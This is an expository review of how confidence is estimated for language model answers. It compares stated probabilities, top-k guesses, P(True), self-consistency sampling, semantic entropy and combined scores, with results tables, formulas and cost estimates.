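Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried the simpler approach of asking chat models directly. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of school science questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 marked the answers. The researchers asked for confidence in four main formats:

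- **Answer and number in one response.** The prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right.
- **Number in a second turn.** The model gives only its answer, and a follow-up message asks for the probability. This costs one short extra call.
- **Several guesses.** The prompt asks for the k best guesses, with a probability for each. The program keeps the guess with the highest probability and uses that probability as the confidence. The paper calls this top-k and tries k = 2 and k = 4, in one response or in two turns.
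- **Phrases.** The model picks from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the program converts the phrase into a number.

In the top-2 format, the reply to the question about the third president might be:

```
G1: Thomas Jefferson
P1: 0.85
G2: John Adams
P2: 0.10
```

Jefferson's confidence is then 85%.

One way to convert a confidence phrase to a probability is to use the average value that 123 people gave it in a social media survey. Another is to measure how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, which requires questions with known answers. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured ones, so the model's accuracy when it used a phrase did not match the probability people attached to it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids the survey by using a prompt that gives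 a probability range for each of its ten phrases, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely".

### One response against ten samples

Tian and colleagues report that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Most of the services they used didn't return token probabilities, so they estimated the probabilities by sampling. Their "label probability" is how often the most common answer appeared in ten samples. Their "Is True" score is P(True) estimated from repeated True/False replies.

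The main result therefore compares one response with ten. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.140 for agreement among ten samples, 0.164 for "Is True", 0.068 for one stated guess and 0.050 for two. Taking 20 samples didn't meaningfully help GPT-3.5. The next table gives the TriviaQA figures for all five models. Selective accuracy is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, so higher is better.

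| | ECE, ten samples | ECE, one stated guess | ECE, two stated guesses | Selective accuracy, ten samples | Selective accuracy, one stated guess | Selective accuracy, two stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.949 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.875 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.918 |
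| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.815 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE for every model, at about a tenth of the cost. But ten samples gave much better selective accuracy than either stated format for two of the five models, Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. A developer who wants to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong would have done better with ten samples on those two. For GPT-4, the difference was small. Part of the advantage of sampling may come from the answers themselves, since the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single one.

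The researchers also rescaled every score with one fitted parameter, which removes much of the difference in calibration. After rescaling, ten samples had a better Brier score than one stated guess for four of the five models on TriviaQA. The stated guess had the better score for four of the five on SciQ and for all five on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that the advantage of asking for a number depends on the questions as well as the model.

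Calibration errors on TruthfulQA stayed large even where stated confidence did better. When the models gave one guess with a stated confidence, ECE ranged from 0.345 to 0.440 across the five models. Asking for four guesses lowered it to 0.198 for GPT-4 but only to 0.372 for Claude 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, but they didn't lower their confidence enough for the harder questions. Only assigning measured values to the phrases brought ECE below 0.15 on every model, and that requires labelled questions.

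The paper defines ECE with the squared gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the usual absolute gap, so a steady gap of 20 points would give 0.04 instead of 0.20. The published figures look unsquared, though. For GPT-3.5's "Is True" score on TruthfulQA, the ECE after rescaling is 0.471 and the Brier score is 0.476. Squared gaps are one component of the Brier score, so if 0.471 were a squared figure, only 0.005 would be left for everything else, and nearly every bin would have to be entirely right or entirely wrong. An absolute gap of 47 points would contribute about 0.22, which leaves a plausible remainder. Comparing these ECEs with each other is still safer than comparing them with figures from other papers.

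Small changes in format also had a large effect on calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.068 if it stated its confidence in the same response and 0.131 if it did so in a second turn. On SciQ, the figures were 0.234 and 0.340. The researchers found no explanation for this sensitivity. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving a number didn't reliably help.

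### Why listing alternatives helps

On SciQ, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people are less overconfident when they have to consider other answers before choosing one. A model that has to name John Adams as well as Jefferson needs to leave some probability for Adams.

The analogy with people is limited. In the one-response format, the model writes the first probability before it writes the second guess, as in the Jefferson example, so seeing the alternatives can't be what lowers the first number. In the two-turn version, the model does see all the guesses first, but for GPT-3.5 this was no better overall. Its ECE was 0.047 on TriviaQA and 0.169 on SciQ, against 0.050 and 0.132 for the one-response format. Asking for several probabilities may be enough to lower the first one.

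The top-k prompt doesn't cap the total probability at 100%, however, so a model can give two rival answers a total of 110%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* therefore asks for all plausible answers, with probabilities that sum to 1 and a "None of the above" option for open-ended questions. On three multiple-choice tests, GPT-4.1's Brier score fell from 0.263 with one stated number to 0.197 with two guesses and 0.163 with the full distribution. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and then to 0.760, so the format improved the ranking as well as the scale.

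Part of that gain comes simply from scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. When the researchers dropped the instruction that they must do so, GPT-4.1's Brier score on the same tests worsened to 0.236. Dividing each probability by the total afterwards improved the score to 0.159, slightly better than when the model adjusted the probabilities itself. On open-ended questions, though, dividing afterwards gave an AUROC of 0.674, against 0.718 when the model made the adjustment.

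Listing alternatives can also do harm. On olympiad maths problems, a small Qwen3 model got 73.4% right when it gave one answer and a confidence, 68.4% when it gave two guesses and 67.0% when it gave a full distribution. Its Brier score worsened from 0.240 to 0.271 and 0.298 respectively. A maths problem usually has one line of working that leads to one result, so the model has few serious alternatives to list, and looking for them seems to interfere with solving the problem.

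Newer tests of the top-k prompt are less favourable than the 2023 results. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compared asking a model for ten guesses with probabilities to sampling ten answers. It tested four small open models on TriviaQA, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. Sampling had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC for five of the six models. For GPT-4.1, the ECE was 0.220 with sampling and 0.338 with ten guesses. Gemma-3-4B was the exception, with ten guesses doing better on both measures. The test doesn't show how two or four guesses would have done.

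Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a joint list can hide overconfidence, because a model can make the numbers add up without any real doubt about its first guess. For example, a model that knows nothing about an actor might, when asked about each year separately, give 60% to his having been born in 1980 and 60% to 1990. These total 120%, which shows that the confidence is unfounded, and dividing by the total brings each down to 50%. They found that such totals tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. Checking for this takes a separate call for each alternative, so the method loses the main attraction of stated confidence, which is that it needs only one call.

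A related prompt asks for several estimates of one probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, showed models a short description and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true, before and after giving them a new piece of information. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in all 15 set-ups, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The reductions ranged from 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. With some models, the averaged estimate also moved up to 13.7 points less in response to the new information. The questions have no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme estimates were better calibrated.

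### Where a number has the advantage

The practical argument has become stronger since 2023, because fewer services now return log-probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, could compare verbalized scores with log-probability scores only on GPT models, because Claude has never returned log-probabilities and Gemini has stopped. The models judged summaries of news articles. The log-probability scores came from G-Eval, which asks for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities.

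Agreement between stated scores and expert ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's agreement with the experts went up and down. On the GPT-5 models, stated scores also held up better on the more subjective criteria. Besides asking for a number, Hsiao's prompt warns the model against overconfidence and has it argue both sides first. The models were also judging other systems' writing, which may be easier than judging their own answers.

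Lin and colleagues gave another reason in 2022. Some systems combine a model with a search engine or other tools, and nobody can compute the probability of their output as a whole. Such a system can still write a number for its confidence, and a user without technical knowledge can ask for it.

In forecasting, there is a different reason to ask for a number, which is that a model may give the same answer every time about an event that is only likely. If it has good grounds to put the chance of an event at 70%, it may still answer "yes" all ten times a program asks whether the event will happen, so agreement will be 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that agreement among ten runs gave significantly less accurate forecasts than asking for the probability, and cost more. The stated probabilities also changed little under different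 prompts, and their Brier scores varied by less than about 0.01.

Newer models tend to give better confidence estimates, at least in some families. In the 2026 benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Brier score fell from 0.251 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.183 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.145 for Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy explains only part of this improvement, because Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than 4.5 (69.0% against 70.8%). Some recent models still do poorly, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose ECE of 0.344 was five times GPT-5's 0.067.

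A prompt can ask for confidence on any numerical scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had models answer a question and give their confidence as a whole number in the same response. On the usual 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.08 across three test sets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.79 and 0.15, although both used only about 20 of the 101 available values. Dai and Wang also tested scales from 0–5 to 0–50, comparing them on metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A score of 1 means no loss. All seven models did better on a 0–20 scale than on 0–100, though GPT-5.2 rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. Switching to 0–20 requires no extra calls, so it is worth trying, but the evidence comes from one prompt at a temperature of zero.

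Recent tests suggest that confidence scores don't depend much on how the request is worded. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two different ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Xia and colleagues compared ten confidence methods, including stated confidence and P(True), on 11 models. Most gave similar scores when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. But the methods also often gave similar scores to two answers to the same question that differed in meaning, even though at most one was usually right.

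## The case for sampling several answers instead

P(True) and stated confidence both rely on a model's assessment of its own answer. The alternative is to ask the original question again and see whether the answer changes. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning with an example in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. A model that knows the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time, while one that doesn't might answer "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin". This evidence comes from the model's behaviour, not from how it has learned to talk about certainty, so it can reveal uncertainty even in a model that writes "90%" after every answer.

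*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to trust samples more than the confidence a model states. Sampling draws directly on the text predictions the model was trained to make, but the model learns phrases such as "I'm 90% sure" from people, who often express their uncertainty inaccurately.

Instruction tuning also affects sampling, because it changes the probabilities that samples come from. If tuning concentrates probability on one answer, as Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022, the samples will agree more often even if the model hasn't become more accurate.

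### Counting agreement

If the answer being scored is ỹ and the M sampled answers are ŷ₁ to ŷ_M, its consistency is

$$C(\tilde{y}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]$$

In the earlier example about the third president, seven of ten samples named Jefferson, two Adams and one Monroe. If four of the seven read "Thomas Jefferson" and three read "It was Jefferson", a program that compares exact text gives "Thomas Jefferson" a score of 0.4 instead of 0.7.

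These scores are rough. Five samples allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the model answers "Jefferson" 70% of the time, the standard error of the score is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.20 with five. An answer the model gives 90% of the time will be unanimous in 35% of sets of ten, and in those sets it gets the same score as an answer the model always gives. Choosing the most common answer also inflates its score. A model that picks at random among four answers is right a quarter of the time at best, but the most common answer in ten samples always scores at least 0.3.

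### Grouping answers by meaning

Matching exact text works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
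4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups.

The second step groups answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "14 July 1789" entails "1789", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters judges entailment. The program gives it the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement that can entail anything. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

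If p(s | x) is the probability of answer s to question x, the probability of group c and the semantic entropy are

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from the paper, three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If they are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", it is grouped with "Paris" because they have the same meaning. The two groups then have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Without grouping, it would be 0.94 in both cases. The entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, so a low value indicates confidence.

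A later version works without log-probabilities by using each group's share of the samples as that group's probability. The ten answers about the third president then have a semantic entropy of 0.80, compared with 1.28 if the two Jefferson phrasings count as different answers.

Entropy reflects how the other answers are spread, which consistency ignores. If seven of ten samples are Jefferson and three are Adams, the entropy is 0.61. If the other three are all different people, it is 0.94, although Jefferson's consistency is 0.7 both times. But semantic entropy is a single score for the whole question, so Jefferson and Adams would get the same score. It also isn't a probability, so measuring its ECE requires first converting it to one using labelled answers. Kuhn and colleagues evaluated it by AUROC.

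### Semantic entropy against P(True)

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. Unlike TriviaQA, CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning (but adjusted for their length) had 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping added only 0.02 to 0.03. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

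P(True) did much worse. The researchers call the gap on TriviaQA dramatic, and they left P(True) out of their opening chart because it would have stretched the scale. However, this didn't test a one-call estimate, because their P(True) prompt listed the sampled answers, as in the strongest version by Kadavath and colleagues, and so needed as many samples as semantic entropy. The prompt also contained ten worked examples instead of 20, and the model was smaller than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. With these models, measuring the spread of the samples worked better than showing them to the model and asking for a verdict.

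Semantic entropy ranked answers best at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones produced more wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues had measured ordinary entropy at a temperature of 1, and according to Kuhn and colleagues, this made sampling look weaker than it was.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a revised method in *Nature* in 2024. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by their research group at the University of Oxford, describes tests on models including GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Falcon, with and without instruction tuning. The questions ranged from trivia to maths and biology. According to the post, semantic entropy beat all the baselines on AUROC and on the accuracy gained by rejecting the most uncertain questions.

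The 2024 version of the method changed how it estimates entropy from a few samples. The formula printed in 2023 averages −ln p over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For the groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that gives (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the "London" group counts as much as one nine times as likely. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, and OATML says this gave much better results. The researchers also fixed token-handling bugs in their code that had made the 2023 results worse.

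Semantic entropy also responds to information in the prompt. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage for each trivia question that made the answer easy to work out, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy was the strongest single method on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

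### Five samples against one stated number

Xiong and colleagues argued against relying on a stated number alone. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B on eight sets of questions covering commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates), professional law and business ethics. Most stated scores fell between 80% and 100%, and they were usually multiples of five. The researchers suggest the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. The average ECE across the eight sets fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's scores were a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

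The researchers then tried four other prompts:

- reason step by step before answering
- give a confidence for each step, then multiply them together
- judge the answer in a separate chat
- list several guesses with probabilities, as Tian and colleagues had done

These prompts often lowered ECE but did little to improve AUROC. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on the school maths problems in GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the stated scores, which had stayed high. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and wrote "100%" every time, which gave it an ECE of 0.064. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "confident" or "cautious" made almost no difference.

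Sampling helped more. The researchers sampled five responses at a temperature of 0.7, usually with a stated score in each, and combined them in one of three ways. The simplest is consistency. The second, Avg-Conf, weights each response by its stated confidence C_i:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

If three responses say Jefferson with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, one says Adams with 60% and one says Monroe with 40%, Jefferson scores 260/360 ≈ 0.72, compared with 0.6 for consistency. When all the stated confidences are the same, the score equals consistency. The third rule, Pair-Rank, applies when each response lists several guesses in order. It ignores the stated confidences and finds the answer probabilities that best fit these orderings, assuming that answer u comes ahead of answer v with probability P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)).

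The next table gives GPT-3.5's AUROC on five of the question sets. The first two columns of figures come from a single response, and the last two come from five.

| | Reasoning, then a stated score | Several guesses with probabilities | Consistency, five samples | Avg-Conf, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| Working out dates | 0.574 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.688 |
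| Commonsense (StrategyQA) | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.733 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.659 | 0.730 | 0.745 |

Consistency across five samples clearly beats a single score stated after reasoning. Its advantage over asking for several guesses in one response comes almost entirely from maths. Without GSM8K, the two methods average 0.681 and 0.675 respectively. The maths comparison is also loose, because GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the problems when it listed guesses without reasoning, so the two methods were scoring very different sets of answers.

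Calibration is harder to compare. Consistency had an average ECE of 0.187 and Avg-Conf had 0.148, against 0.250 for one stated score after reasoning. The paper reports both 0.178 and 0.246 for several guesses in one response, so it is unclear whether Consistency was better calibrated than that prompt.

The gain was also smaller for GPT-4. Across six question sets, the average AUROC was 0.669 for consistency, 0.669 for Avg-Conf and 0.676 for Pair-Rank. The plain prompt for one stated score averaged 0.655 on the same sets, although the different prompts would have produced some different answers. Pair-Rank was better calibrated than consistency, with an ECE of 0.069 against 0.120. Avg-Conf had the best AUROC on five of the six sets, but on GSM8K it scored 0.410, worse than guessing, while consistency scored 0.844.

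Xiong and colleagues recommend asking the model for several guesses, sampling its response repeatedly, and using Pair-Rank if the exact probability matters or Avg-Conf to catch errors. The GSM8K result is a reason to test Avg-Conf on similar questions first. Xiong and colleagues also tried rewording the question or adding a misleading hint to each sample, but asking the same question five times gave the best average AUROC.

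### Errors that every sample repeats

The main objection to repeated sampling is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A model that has learned a false fact in training will repeat it, and its semantic entropy will be low. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar acknowledges that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. The researchers claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change when someone asks again.

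Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took each model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well each score separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA.

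| | Repeated errors, semantic entropy | Repeated errors, P(True) | Varying errors, semantic entropy | Varying errors, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

On SciQ, semantic entropy was again better on varying errors for all four models, and P(True) was better on repeated errors for three of them. Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors partly by definition. If all the samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower, so the best possible AUROC from those same samples is 0.5. The few figures slightly above 0.5 presumably come from a separate set of samples or a different way of estimating the entropy.

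Which score is better overall depends on what share of a model's errors repeat. AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for repeated and non-repeated errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Based on the TriviaQA figures, P(True) does better than semantic entropy once repeated errors make up about 43% of all errors for Llama and between 15% and 20% for the other three models. In the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer for six of the 17 errors (about 35%) by two recent models. That share would probably be lower with 15 samples, which give a model more chances to vary its answer.

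Tan and colleagues counted errors on SciQ for Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, sampling will miss a larger share of errors as models improve.

A second model can help catch repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues trained one classifier on the internal activations of the answering model and another on those of a second model as it read the answer. Adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ from 0.825 to 0.879. This method requires access to both models' activations and a set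 of labelled answers. Someone who can only see text could still ask a second model the same question and check whether it agrees.

### The cost of the extra answers

Semantic entropy typically takes five to ten samples in addition to the answer. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which needs a check in both directions. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group usually takes far fewer checks. OATML estimates the total at around ten times the computation of a single answer and says five samples are plenty. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain beyond ten samples. These estimates predate reasoning models, whose samples are much longer.

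Gal, the senior researcher on the *Nature* paper, replies in the University of Oxford announcement that answers are cheap to generate and that the extra computation is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. This argument is stronger for short answers to important questions than for a service that has to score every response.

Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by training a simple classifier (a probe) to predict from a model's internal activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires ten samples for each question but no record of which answers were right, and the trained probe needs only one answer. On kinds of question that weren't in its training data, it beat similar probes trained on right and wrong answers by between 2 and 11 points of AUROC, depending on the model. It still performed worse than semantic entropy itself and,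 like P(IK), requires access to the model's internals.

### Grouping long answers

Grouping works well for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the classifier's judgements by hand on each question set and found about 93% correct on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and accuracy fell to 61%. The groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares answers, because the classifier may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

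Some errors come from deciding how much detail matters when comparing answers. In one of OATML's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so semantic entropy was high although the answers didn't conflict. In another, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. OATML recommends checking some real examples before using the method, but says that comparing two answers is generally much easier for models than answering the original question.

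Longer answers are harder to group, because two paragraphs that agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth would fall into separate groups. With enough facts, almost every sample would form a group of its own. The method in the *Nature* paper instead extracts the claims from a paragraph, writes questions that each claim would answer, and measures the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This shows which claims are doubtful, but it takes many more model calls. A paragraph with ten claims, two questions for each claim and five answers to each question would need 100 short generations, plus the calls to extract the claims, write the questions and group the answers.

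## Which is more accurate for the money

Asking a model how sure it is costs almost nothing, while sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as sampling one. Whether repeated sampling gives more accurate confidence estimates depends on the model, the questions, and the metric. Switching to a different metric sometimes changes which method ranks higher.

### The bill for one question

In May 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*). Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and the reply takes 1,500, most of them reasoning.

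| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 200 | 1,500 | $0.0184 |
| A stated number added to the answer | 20 | 8 | $0.0001 |
| A True/False call | 300 | 1 | $0.0006 |
| A True/False call that rereads the reasoning | 1,800 | 1 | $0.0036 |
| A True/False call that reasons for 1,500 tokens | 300 | 1,501 | $0.0186 |
| Ten sampled answers | 2,000 | 15,000 | $0.1840 |

Asking for a stated number adds less than 1% to the price of the answer, and the plain True/False call adds about 3%. Billing the question only once would barely reduce the price of ten samples, because the ten replies alone cost $0.18.

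A check costs as much as a new answer if the model reasons before giving its verdict. Rereading the earlier reasoning is cheaper because input tokens cost a sixth as much as output tokens. A check that both rereads the earlier reasoning and reasons again costs $0.0216, more than the original answer. A developer has reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro returns no token probabilities. If so, the plain True/False call gives only a verdict, with no measure of confidence.

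A True/False call has less of a price advantage over another sample when answers are short. A 20-token answer costs $0.00064, and the True/False call costs almost the same. Real replies can be much shorter than 1,500 tokens. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues put the cost of ten Gemini samples on medical exam questions at $0.0202, or about $0.002 each, which buys no more than 170 output tokens. A True/False call would add about 30% to the cost of one such answer.

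### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues ran the fullest comparison at equal budgets, testing gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The others were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, and 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

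Each model answered each question ten times and stated its confidence each time. To simulate a budget of five samples, the researchers repeatedly drew five of the ten answers at random, took the most common one and scored it. Stated confidence is the average confidence the model gave with that answer, and the combined score averages this with the answer's consistency. The table gives the AUROC for each score, averaged over the models and tasks, and the cost per question at the Gemini prices above. The researchers' science group includes health and economics.

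| | Samples | Cost | Maths | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | $0.02 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Consistency | 2 | $0.04 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | $0.04 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Combined | 2 | $0.04 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Consistency | 5 | $0.09 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Stated confidence | 5 | $0.09 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
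| Combined | 5 | $0.09 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Consistency | 8 | $0.15 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | $0.15 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 8 | $0.15 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

At equal budgets, stated confidence beats consistency on average in all three groups. But a developer is more likely to be comparing one stated number with several samples. Eight samples beat one number by 0.081 in maths, 0.017 in science and 0.028 in the humanities, but cost eight times as much. Outside maths, five samples are hardly better than one number in the humanities and slightly worse in science.

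Even the gain in maths comes largely from AIME. Without its 60 problems, the average maths AUROC is 0.737 for one stated number, 0.712 for agreement among five samples and 0.742 for agreement among eight. On AIME, the stated number had an AUROC of 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.076 across the random draws, while agreement among eight samples reached 0.900. Sampling may be well suited to competition problems, but 60 are too few to show how large its advantage is.

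Law is another exception to the average result. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574, little better than guessing, and averaging eight raised it only to 0.594. Since averaging reduces random variation, the stated numbers probably carry little information about which legal answers are right. Consistency did better at every budget, with 0.614 for two samples and 0.668 for eight. It was also slightly better in physics and engineering at eight samples.

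The main experiment used a prompt asking the models to reflect on how certain they were, which may have put the stated number at a disadvantage in maths. In a separate comparison, a plain request for a number had an AUROC of 0.732 in maths, against 0.694 for that prompt. The plain request was also slightly better in science and slightly worse in the humanities.

Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the scores for the same total number of tokens. Consistency was much weaker with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong, possibly because longer reasoning lets the model reject alternatives before it answers, so fewer of them appear as different final answers. Long reasoning makes each sample more expensive and may also make it less informative.

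### Two samples and a number

The combined score in the table is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{c}$$

where C is the consistency of the chosen answer and c̄ is the average confidence stated by the samples that gave it. Suppose the question is again who was the third president, and both samples say Jefferson, with confidences of 90% and 80%. The score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If one sample says Jefferson with 90% and the other says Adams with 80%, the software picks one at random. Jefferson would then score ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

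With two samples, an answer they agree on can rank below one they disagree on only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points lower. That should be rare, because models seldom state a confidence below 50%. The formula therefore usually ranks agreed answers above disputed ones and uses stated confidence to order the answers within each group. The exact weights should hardly matter, and Del and colleagues found that AUROC stayed nearly constant over a wide range of weights, falling only near the extremes, where one signal gets almost no weight.

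Agreement between two samples does badly alone for the same reason. It can take only two values, so right and wrong answers often get the same score. Adding the model's stated confidence breaks these ties at almost no extra cost.

Averaging consistency with stated confidence has an advantage over Avg-Conf, the rule that Xiong and colleagues recommended for catching errors. If every sample agrees, Avg-Conf is 1 whether the model stated 60% or 95% each time, but the average would be 0.80 in the first case and 0.975 in the second. This difference matters when the model repeats an error in every sample, because only the stated confidence can then lower the score.

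Two samples combined this way cost about $0.037 at the Gemini prices, compared with $0.147 for eight samples. They had a higher AUROC than eight-sample consistency in all three groups and on 15 of the 17 tasks, falling short only on law (by 0.014) and AIME (by 0.005). Combining eight samples instead of two raised AUROC by a further 0.042 in maths and about 0.02 in the other groups, but cost four times as much.

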